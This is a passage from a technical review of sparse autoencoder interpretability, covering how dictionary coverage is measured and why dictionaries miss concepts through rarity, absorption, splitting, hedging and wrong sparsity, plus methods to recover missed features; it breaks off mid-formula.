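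Other low scores were partly due to the labels. The latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, including some whose orange feathers were on the underside, so they detected the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", some of the birds that activated the latents had stripes, but the labels didn't always record them. A matching score therefore depends on both the dictionary and the labels, and it can't measure coverage of concepts that nobody labelled.

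### Benchmarks for language models

SAEBench is a widely used collection of tests for SAEs trained on language models. Its *sparse probing* test is the closest to a coverage test. It selects the latents that best predict a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a text, and trains a classifier on them. If the classifier is accurate with only a few latents, the dictionary represents the concept compactly. Another test, for *absorption*, looks for latents that fail to activate on some examples of their concept because a more specific latent activates instead. A third test, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about something without altering others.

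Dictionaries that have learned little can still score well on these tests. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with partly random ones. In one version, the dictionary directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder weights were random and fixed, so training could change only the thresholds and the dictionary. The partly random SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing, while the ordinary ones scored 0.72 on both.

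This doesn't show that the ordinary SAEs learned nothing, because the partly random SAEs could learn too. Their encoders were free to learn, and a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have turned by 37 degrees. But a sparse probing score of 0.72 is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's features if a partly random one scores 0.69.

Sparse probing also separates different designs poorly. When Chen and colleagues compared seven kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, all scored between 0.956 and 0.959. (These scores are much higher than Korznikov and colleagues', probably because the classifiers could use more latents.) Scores on the absorption test, where lower is better, varied much more, from 0.004 for Group Bias Adaptation to 0.136 for the standard design. Two dictionaries can therefore be equally good for classifying text while one has many more blind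 spots in its individual latents.

There is better evidence that the board-game and photograph tests respond to learning. Coverage fell sharply when Karvonen and colleagues used a random network, and the matching score fell when Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE. Neither study tried the partly random SAEs, which are harder to tell apart from trained ones.

### Specificity and sensitivity

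People usually interpret a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. This shows whether the concept is present when the latent is active, but not whether the latent is active when the concept is present. Anthropic's researchers call the first *specificity* and the second *sensitivity*:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent active})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{latent active} \mid \text{concept present})$$

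These are the same as precision and recall. (In medical testing, "specificity" has a different meaning, the share of healthy people who test negative.)

A latent can have high specificity but low sensitivity. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages about the brain, and a latent is active in 200 of them and in 10 other passages. Its specificity is about 95% (200 of 210), but its sensitivity is only 20% (200 of 1,000). A researcher who reads only the active passages will conclude that it is an excellent brain latent, because they won't see the 800 brain passages it missed.

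Sensitivity is harder to measure because someone has to find the passages where the concept is present without using the latent. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers used a language model to find them. They took four concepts whose latents they had featured in earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 passages of 128 tokens from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the passages rated 9 or 10 and counted a latent as active on a passage if it responded to any token in it. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test, which left brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions.

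The featured latents were inactive in most of the relevant passages. The brain science latent, for example, didn't respond to a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. For each concept, the featured latent was among the most sensitive 0.1–10% of latents in the dictionary, but the latents that were more sensitive were often harder to interpret or less specific. The one that responded to the most brain science passages seemed to detect descriptions of experiments on people. The best result was for tourist attractions, where a latent for the history of such places was active in every passage rated 9 or 10.

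Other latents covered some of the missing cases. One was active close to the word "brain", often where the featured latent was inactive. The researchers suggest that families of latents represent broad topics together, much as groups of latents represented the pieces on a chessboard. But they could not account for every clear example of a concept this way, and they mention undiscovered features as one possible reason.

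The ratings may make the latents look worse than they are. "Brain science" is the researchers' label, and it may not match what the latent represents. If the latent represents something narrower, such as academic discussion of the mind, its inactivity on text about nerve fibres isn't a mistake. Either way, for someone who relies on the label, an inactive "brain science" latent is poor evidence that a passage has nothing to do with the brain.

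### Do the concepts account for the network's predictions?

All these tests need a list of concepts. Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed another approach in 2020, a *completeness score* that asks whether a set of concepts contains enough information for the network to do its task. (The completeness score for attribution graphs is a different measure.)

Split a classifier into an early part, which produces the activation, and a late part $h$, which turns the activation into a prediction. Let $v(x)$ be the list of concept scores for input $x$, which measure how strongly each concept direction is present in the activation. A learned function $g$ tries to rebuild the activation from those scores alone. If $y$ is the correct label, $f(x)$ the original network's prediction and $a$ the accuracy of random guessing, then

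$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\max_g P\big(h(g(v(x))) = y\big) - a}{P\big(f(x) = y\big) - a}$$

Suppose a network with ten equally common classes is 90% accurate, and its accuracy falls to 74% when it uses only the concept scores. Random guessing is 10% accurate, so the completeness score is $(74 - 10)/(90 - 10) = 0.8$. This means the concepts account for 80% of the network's advantage over guessing.

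If the researchers have trained $g$ well, a low score shows that the set of concepts lacks something the network uses, even if nobody can name it. A high score is less informative. If the set has as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions, the unprocessed concept scores determine the whole activation, so even random directions would give a perfect score if $g$ could be any function. The score also depends on the task. A set that is complete for telling zebras from lions could contain nothing about whether the animal is injured.

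### Estimating what no dictionary has found

Researchers can also look for gaps in coverage without a list by comparing several dictionaries. If they train two SAEs on the same activations and change only the random starting weights (the *seed*), each may find features that the other misses. The comparison doesn't reveal features that both miss, but the overlap gives a hint of how many there are.

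The amount of overlap depends on how researchers measure it. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which the overlap was as low as 30%. In their own experiments on a language model, Song and colleagues matched the latents of two TopK dictionaries one-to-one and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.80, or most could be almost identical while the rest are unrelated, so the average doesn't show what share of latents the dictionaries had in common.

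Chen and colleagues used a stricter measure and found far less agreement. They trained TopK SAEs with about 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On average, only 0.32% of the latents in one dictionary (about 210) had a similarity above 0.9 with any latent in another. Nearly all of these were among the 10% of latents with the highest peak strength.

Song and colleagues also tested whether agreement between dictionaries indicates that they are correct. They trained SAEs on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions. The average similarity between dictionaries from different seeds rose and fell with their similarity to the true features, which reached 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for the standard design. In 8 dimensions, even a random direction typically has a similarity of nearly 0.7 with the closest of 16 others if we ignore signs, so 0.63 may be little better than chance. The SAEs had exactly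 as many latents as there were features, which researchers can't arrange for a language model.

Ecologists use overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If 30% of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of the population. This method is called *capture-recapture*. If the catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish and $m$ fish appear in both, the estimated population is

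$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two dictionaries each have 131,072 latents and share 30% of them, or about 39,300. The formula gives an estimate of about 437,000 features in total. Together, the dictionaries contain about 223,000 different latents, so roughly 214,000 features would be missing from both.

The calculation assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, which isn't true of SAEs. Suppose a network has 100 common features, which each dictionary finds with 90% probability, and 900 rare ones, which each finds with 10% probability. Each dictionary then finds about 180 features, 90 of each kind. About 90 features appear in both dictionaries, and 81 of those are from the common group. The estimate is $180 \times 180 / 90 = 360$, although there are 1,000 features. The common features increase the overlap, so the calculation underestimates how many rare features are missing.

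Spurious latents have the opposite effect. If each of these dictionaries also contains 120 latents that match nothing in the network or in the other dictionary, the estimate rises to $300 \times 300 / 90 = 1{,}000$. This is correct only because the two errors cancel. With more spurious latents, the estimate would be too high.

The estimate also depends on the threshold for a match, since a stricter one reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. The formula gives about 20 million features for a fairly small language model when applied to Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.32%. Some of the unmatched latents are probably the same feature learned at a slightly different angle, and others may be artefacts.

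Spurious latents can also recur across dictionaries. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that finding a feature in several dictionaries doesn't validate its meaning, and SAEs trained in the same way may share the same mistakes. High agreement also doesn't prove that a dictionary is complete. In Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic experiment, three of the designs found almost only the most common features, so dictionaries trained with these designs could agree closely and still miss more than 90% of the features.

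## Why do dictionaries miss concepts that the network represents?

A dictionary can miss a concept because the concept is too rare to get its own latent, or because training spreads it across latents that mainly respond to other things. Sometimes a suitable latent exists, but researchers mislabel it. A larger dictionary helps with rare concepts but can make some of the other problems worse. Curved features and encoder mistakes, covered in an earlier section, also contribute.

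### Rare concepts

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But even in the largest SAE, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The researchers looked for a concept by giving Claude a prompt that named it and taking the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. This search could miss a borough latent that ranked outside the top five or had a poor explanation, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

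They then looked for 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that came up often in text like the SAE's training data almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In every SAE, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live latents, so the SAE had roughly an even chance of including a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

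Training such a dictionary would take a great deal of computing power. The computing power needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, and Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of data needed to grow in proportion to the number of latents. If so, 100 times as many latents would take about 10,000 times as much computing power.

Dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts partly because a latent for a common feature usually lowers the average loss more than one for a rare feature. In the model that Michaud and colleagues used, an SAE trained on only simple on-off features learns them from most to least common as it grows.

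The other reason is that rare features are slow to learn. Vafaii and colleagues show that in ordinary training, the same error in a latent's direction produces a smaller correction when the feature is rarer. If the $i$-th most common of $K$ features has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the slowest takes at least $K^{\alpha}$ times as long to learn as the fastest. With $\alpha = 1$ and 1,000 features, that is at least 1,000 times as long. An SAE might therefore fail to learn a rare feature even when it has unused latents, as the largest Claude SAE did.

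Chris Olah of Anthropic argued in 2024 that most of a network's features may be too rare to find. His examples included the San Francisco coffee shops from the first section, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features as a 13-million-latent SAE had found. Claude could also identify Olah, although the team was far from finding a latent for him. Networks may also have features for memorized passages, each active on almost nothing else. Such features could be the vast majority, though each would matter less because it is so seldom active.

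By the frequency rule, finding features a hundred times rarer would take more than a billion live latents. Olah left open whether someone could invent a method efficient enough to do this.

Claude may not have a separate feature for each place it knows about. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary can identify by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The frequency results are therefore good evidence about which concepts get their own latents, but weaker evidence about how many features the network has.

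### Absorption

A latent for a common concept sometimes fails to activate on clear examples of it, which frequency can't explain. One cause is *absorption*, in which a more specific latent activates in place of the general one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using first letters, because every word has a known first letter and language models can usually name it.

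Suppose a network has a feature for "starts with S" with direction $(1, 0)$ and one for the word "short" with direction $(0, 1)$. Each has strength 1 when present. The activation for "sun" is then $(1, 0)$, and the activation for "short" is $(1, 1)$, because "short" also starts with S. An SAE with two latents can rebuild both activations perfectly in either of these ways:

| | One latent per feature | Absorption |
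|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general latent | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Direction of the specific latent | $(0, 1)$ | $(0.71, 0.71)$ |
| Active on "sun" | General, strength 1 | General, strength 1 |
| Active on "short" | Both, strength 1 each | Specific only, strength 1.41 |
| Total strength on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Absorption has the lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The encoder can easily produce it by having the general latent compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which is 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". This latent detects "starts with S, except for *short*", though a researcher would call it the "starts with S" latent.

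Chanin and colleagues found this case in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 looked like a good detector for words that start with S, with an $F_1$ score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity. But it activated about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it contributed about as much of the probe's direction.

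They then tested whether the model relied on this contribution. Deleting latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than deleting any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect.

An experiment on artificial data showed that dependence between features causes absorption. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they were independent. Absorption appeared when the researchers made one feature occur only when another was present, without changing how often the first occurred.

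"A is for Absorption" measures absorption in language models by finding words on which a linear probe recognized the first letter but no latent for that letter activated. It counts a word if one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other latent. Every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed some absorption, and larger and sparser SAEs showed more. The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the letter together or where the general latent is only weakened.

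Absorption also occurs outside spelling. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found it in SAEs trained on visual data, both in this all-or-nothing form and in a form that varies by degree. Absorption may also be one reason the brain science latent in the last section was inactive on so many passages about the brain.

Theoretical work suggests that better training wouldn't remove the problem. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts naturally create solutions with absorbed features, where training can settle. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionaries reliably keep two features apart when switching one off leaves the possible values of the other unchanged. "Starts with S" and "short" don't meet this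 condition, because a word that doesn't start with S can't be "short".

Strict subtypes are common outside spelling too. Every dog is an animal, so an "animal" latent could fail to activate on dogs. But the rate of absorption for first letters may be a poor guide to the rate for concepts like these.

### Splitting

In *splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent from a smaller SAE. The smallest Claude SAE had one San Francisco latent, the middle-sized SAE had two, and the largest had eleven. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital "L" and words starting with a lowercase "l".

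A concept split across several latents can be detected by training a classifier on the single best latent for the concept, then adding the next best. If the $F_1$ score rises by more than 0.03, the second latent is counted as part of the concept. The second latent helped a lot for "L" but made little difference for "N".

Splitting is less harmful than absorption because the pieces are usually easy to recognize, and together they cover the concept. But a concept that has been split can still look absent to someone who expects a single latent for it. New latents in a larger dictionary aren't always pieces of old ones. For example, the two larger Claude SAEs had earthquake latents near their San Francisco latents, and the smallest SAE had no matching latents nearby.

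### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. When a dictionary has room for only one latent, it may blend the features together, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls *hedging*.

In one of their examples, feature A appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature B on another 10%. B never appears alone. Both features have strength 1, their directions are at right angles, and the SAE has a single latent. If the latent points exactly along A, the reconstruction is perfect when A is alone and has a squared error of 1 when B is also present, which averages 0.1 over all inputs. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards B adds a small error when A is alone but more than halves the error when both are present, so the average falls to about 0.07.

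The SAE therefore does better with a direction that matches neither feature. Someone who searches the dictionary for B will find no latent for it, only a trace of B in a latent that looks like A.

Hedging can occur whenever two features are correlated, even if neither implies the other. If they occur together more often than chance, the latent for one includes a positive component of the other, although a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this. If they occur together less often than chance, the component is negative, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

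To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, it should lose those parts. They measured how far each old latent moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted its movement along random directions. They also trained a copy without extra latents for just as long, to separate the effect of the new latents from that of the extra training.

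Hedging appeared in every dictionary tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, but was much worse in those with 4,096 or fewer. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B learned to respond to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", a piece of web code used mainly to link CSS files.

Changing the size of the dictionary can't solve both problems:

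| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Which features have latents | Both | Only one |
| What rewards it | The sparsity penalty | The reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

The largest dictionaries tested for hedging had about 65,000 latents, and the models were small. If networks have far more features than any dictionary has latents, even the largest SAEs probably hedge to some extent.

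### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still be inaccurate if its $L_0$, the average number of active latents, is set incorrectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the correct $L_0$ is the average number of features that are really active. Researchers often treat $L_0$ as a free choice between fewer active latents, which are easier to read, and more, which give a better reconstruction.

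In one experiment, an SAE with an $L_0$ of 5 was trained on artificial activations made from 50 features, 11 of which were active on average. The latents it learned were mixtures of correlated features, yet its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary that had the 50 correct directions but could also use only 5 latents at a time. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error at the same sparsity would therefore favor the incorrect dictionary.

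The correct dictionary isn't even a stable solution when $L_0$ is too low. In a smaller experiment with five features and a true $L_0$ of 2, the researchers started an SAE at the correct dictionary but set its $L_0$ to 1.8, and training moved it away. They also prove this happens in general, because there is always some direction in which mixing lowers the error.

Setting $L_0$ too low does more damage than setting it too high. In the larger experiment, a low $L_0$ corrupted every latent, while a high one left many of them correct. An SAE that started with a low $L_0$ also did not fully recover when the researchers raised it to the correct value during training. Negative mixtures may be the hardest to notice. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely appear together. Such a latent might fail to activate on an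 essay that discusses both.

Nobody knows the correct $L_0$ for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between the latents' directions, which was lowest at the correct value in their artificial data. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an $L_0$. In Gemma 2 2B, their estimate matched the $L_0$ that scored best on sparse probing, but this adds only modest support, since partly random dictionaries score nearly as well as ordinary ones on such tests.

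### Units that respond to absence

Researchers can also overlook a concept that has a suitable unit because they misread what the unit detects. Hesse and colleagues say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. One example is the Irish setter unit from the first section, which is more active when a picture contains no snouts of other breeds.

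They prove that networks can contain such neurons by constructing one. It needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and some source of positive input. For a simplified setter unit, let $c$ be 1 if the picture shows a reddish coat and $s$ be 1 if it shows another breed's snout. Then

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - s)$$

is 1 for a reddish coat without the wrong snout, and 0 otherwise.

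Someone who labelled this unit from the inputs that activate it most would see dogs with reddish coats and call it "reddish coat". None of these pictures contains another breed's snout, but none contains a bicycle either, so they don't show which absence matters. The informative pictures have both the coat and the wrong snout, and they never appear among the top examples. Even on those pictures, the unit's output may not help, because ReLU turns negative values into zero and makes a suppressed unit look the same as one with no input.

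*Attribution* methods have a related problem. They divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input, and a snout that isn't in the picture gets none because it has no pixels. In a picture of a spaniel, the snout would count against "Irish setter", but researchers usually explain a class with pictures of that class, and some methods discard the sign of the result.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated both failures on a small network they built by hand to detect rightward motion in the absence of leftward motion. Neither standard method showed that leftward motion suppressed the output.

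Their experiments concern neurons in image networks, not SAE latents, but absorption produces latents that fit their definition. The "starts with S" latent encodes the absence of "short", because the feature for "short" switches it off. Its top examples would all be words that start with S and would not show the exception, so the usual way of labelling latents is poorly suited to detecting absorption.

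### A theory of atomic features

Many researchers doubt that latents correspond to anything fixed in the network, because latents split, merge and disappear as dictionaries change. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) offers a more optimistic account. It starts from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most $K$ directions, called *atoms*, from a fixed set of $M$. The hypothesis also requires the atoms to be distinct enough that their strengths can be recovered from the sum.

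If the atoms also occur in enough different combinations, only one dictionary is efficient. Any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many directions on some inputs.

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than $M$ and make errors. For these, the theory has a *recovery principle*, which guarantees that a dictionary finds the most common atoms. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. A dictionary with $m$ latents, the right sparsity and close to the lowest possible error recovers atom $i$ if

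$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the first $m$. As the dictionary grows, this sum shrinks and more atoms pass the test.

The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data should share many latents, for atoms common in both datasets.
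3. A broad concept that disappears as dictionaries grow should return in still larger ones, together with its subtypes.

Splitting can reverse as a dictionary grows, although it looks like a one-way process. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with one latent available for them learns a blend that is active for every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent is active for all pets. With three, it can have a latent for each atom, including "pet".

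Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs matched a latent in every larger SAE when compared by direction. Comparing when the latents were active gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26–59% of latents matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the share never exceeded 15%.

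For the third prediction, they looked for latents that detect places, species and the first letters of words at several levels of detail. Average detection at every level was best in one of the two largest SAEs. The letter "a" showed the predicted disappearance and return:

| Latents in the SAE | Share of "ab", "ap" and "as" examples that the best "a" latent detected |
|---|---|
| 512 | 88–99% |
| 2,048 | 24–39% |
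| 131,072 | 93–98% |

The smaller SAEs in this test could use only 32 latents at a time, while the largest could use 128. When the researchers let the smaller ones use 128 too, the dip disappeared. Much of the splitting that people attribute to dictionary size may therefore come from setting $L_0$, the number of latents active at a time, too low.

This could also help explain why Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger SAEs, while these results suggest that large SAEs recover broad concepts. An ordinary sparsity penalty always falls when an SAE uses less total strength, but an SAE allowed to use the correct number of latents gains nothing by leaving one out. The theory also assumes that the strengths of a broad atom and its subtypes vary separately. In the "short" example they were always equal, so one latent could replace two without error. Nobody has shown which assumption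 is closer to the truth for language models.

The match between latents is also only indirect evidence for atoms, because a similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard and SAEs of different sizes could share the same artefacts. The formal guarantee is weak too. If the frequency of the $i$-th atom is proportional to $i^{-2}$, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, though SAEs recovered far more atoms in simulations. The theory leaves out noise and dense signals, which may account for part of the error that SAEs leave in language models.

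The largest gap is that Peng and colleagues tested the theory on embedding models, which summarize a finished text. A chatbot's activations change from token to token and must support its next prediction. The paper suggests testing the theory next on the residual stream, the source of activations for most of the SAEs in this section.

Even if the theory holds there, it helps little with rare concepts. The recovery principle covers the most common atoms first, which agrees with the frequency results from Claude. Larger dictionaries with the right sparsity might restore the "starts with S" latent, but a latent for a San Francisco coffee shop would still require a dictionary with a billion latents or more.

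## Can missed features be recovered?

Researchers can recover some missed features, but the method depends on why the dictionary missed them. They can train on text where a rare concept is common, change the loss to recover an absorbed concept, or use a stronger encoder if the original was too weak. Two newer approaches don't use a sparse dictionary. One uses a language model to describe each activation in words, and the other returns to analyzing the network's own neurons.

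### Narrower training text

Templeton and colleagues found in Claude that a dictionary with N live latents has about an even chance of including a concept that appears once every N tokens. One way to catch rarer concepts is to enlarge the dictionary, and another is to change the training text so that they appear more often.

Suppose a disease comes up once in 10 million tokens of general text, always in medical passages, which make up 1% of that text. In medical text alone, it comes up once in 100,000 tokens. A dictionary trained on medical text would need about 100,000 live latents, instead of 10 million, for an even chance of including the disease.

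*Resurrecting the Salmon* tested this idea with 195,000 medical questions and answers, or about 50 million tokens. The researchers trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared them with Google's public SAEs, which have the same numbers of latents but were trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every sparsity tested. Some of their latents were specific to concepts such as "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations".

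The gain may not all come from medical concepts. About 183,000 of the examples came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, so an SAE could improve its score by learning how such questions are written. The largest dictionaries also had about one latent for every 47 training tokens, which leaves little data for each latent. The paper concludes that SAEs of a reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Explained variance can't establish this, since some SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests explained 71% of the variance while recovering fewer than 10% of the features.

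Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2025), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, combined narrower text with a different loss. They selected the text by dense retrieval, which turns passages into vectors and picks those closest to a query or to some examples. They then trained on a *tilted* loss, which gives more weight to the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on input $i$ and there are $N$ inputs, the tilted loss is

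$$L_t = \frac{1}{t} \ln\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\ell_i}\right)$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the loss on the single worst input.

Suppose an SAE has a loss of 1 on each of 999 passages and 6 on one passage about a rare concept. It has room for one more latent, which could either lower the loss on each of the 999 passages by 0.01 or lower the loss on the rare passage to 1. The first option reduces the average loss by about 0.01 and the second by 0.005, so ordinary training would use the latent for the 999 passages. With $t = 1$, the first option reduces the tilted loss by about 0.009 and the second by 0.14, so training on the tilted loss would use the latent for the rare concept.

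Muhamed and colleagues report that their SAEs captured more of a subject's rare concepts than general-purpose ones did. They also used the SAEs to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy for the group the classifier served worst was 12.5% higher than with a general-purpose SAE. This result shows that the specialised latents are useful, but it is little evidence about rare concepts, because gender is not a rare concept in biographies.

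A tilted loss also draws latents towards passages that are hard for uninteresting reasons, such as garbled text. With either method, someone has to choose the subject first. A safety team that suspects a model has a feature for tampering with evidence could retrieve text about tampering and train on that, but neither method would help if the team hadn't thought of tampering.

### A second dictionary for the error

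Researchers can also train a second SAE on the first one's reconstruction error and add the two reconstructions. They don't need to choose a subject, because the second SAE learns from whatever the first left out.

Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, and these SAEs explained 46% and 41% of the variance in those parts, respectively. These results suggest that if a first SAE leaves 20% of the activations' variance unexplained, half of it linear and half nonlinear, adding similar SAEs would cut the unexplained variance to roughly 11%. But the combined SAEs use more latents on each input, so they should be compared with a single SAE that has as many active latents, which might do just as well.

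Whether the second SAE finds the right features depends on why the first one missed them. In the hedging example from the last section, the first SAE's single latent points 17 degrees away from feature A, towards feature B. The part it leaves out is perpendicular to that latent, and so 17 degrees away from B. A second SAE would probably learn that direction. Its cosine similarity with B is 0.96, high enough to count as a match in most coverage tests.

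Absorption, however, can leave no error for a second SAE to learn from. In the "starts with S" example, the dictionary with absorption rebuilds the activation for "short" perfectly, even though the general latent fails to activate on that word.

### Nested dictionaries

*Matryoshka* SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, target absorption directly. Bart Bussmann and colleagues, who proposed them for this purpose in 2025, put the latents in a fixed order and required the first few to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes, the reconstruction part of the loss is

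$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

To see why this discourages absorption, take the activation for "short", $(1, 1)$, and suppose the smallest group contains only the "starts with S" latent, with direction $(1, 0)$. If that latent is active, the smallest group rebuilds $(1, 0)$, with a squared error of 1. If a "short" latent has absorbed it, the smallest group rebuilds $(0, 0)$, with a squared error of 2. The full dictionary is exact in both cases. Absorption now adds 1 to the squared error and reduces total strength by only 0.59, so it lowers the loss only if the sparsity penalty has a weight above about 1.7.

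Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption, with slightly worse reconstruction. However, the design also introduces some hedging, because the smallest group has far fewer latents than the network has features (see the last section). In the example, the smallest group could lower its error further by tilting the "starts with S" latent towards "short". The design also does little for rare concepts, which may be why Matryoshka SAEs recovered fewer than 10% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic test.

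### Encoders that work step by step

An ordinary encoder computes all the latents at once, and this works reliably only if the dictionary's directions are nearly at right angles. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced it with *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm that picks one latent at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the dictionary direction that best matches the remainder.
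3. Give that latent the strength that explains as much of the remainder as possible, and subtract its contribution.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

This can handle a case that O'Neill and colleagues proved impossible for the usual encoder. Three features lie in a plane with their directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ 120 degrees apart, and the first two are active with strength 1. Matching pursuit then proceeds as follows:

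| Step | Strength of first latent | Strength of second latent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The strengths get closer to the correct values with every step, and the third latent stays at zero.

Costa and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. With 10 steps per image, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of four ordinary designs levelled off. It also needed half as many weights, because the encoder uses the dictionary's directions. The latents chosen in the early steps looked like whole digits, and later ones added individual pen strokes. Because the method builds up from coarse to fine, it might suit hierarchical concepts.

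Matching pursuit is slow, since an activation that needs 100 latents takes 100 sequential steps. It also doesn't always prevent absorption. Given the dictionary with absorption from the "short" example, it would choose the "short" latent first, and nothing would be left to explain. The main experiments decomposed images rather than a network's activations, and earlier attempts to use search algorithms on language models had mixed results, so it isn't clear how many missed features matching pursuit would recover in language models.

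### Describing activations in words

All these methods still produce a list of latents that someone has to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the network under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* must rebuild the activation from that description alone. It is a copy of the network's layers up to the one under study, with a learned linear map that converts its final activation into the reconstruction.

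Writing $z$ for the description that the verbalizer produces from activation $h$, and $R(z)$ for the rebuilt activation, training minimizes

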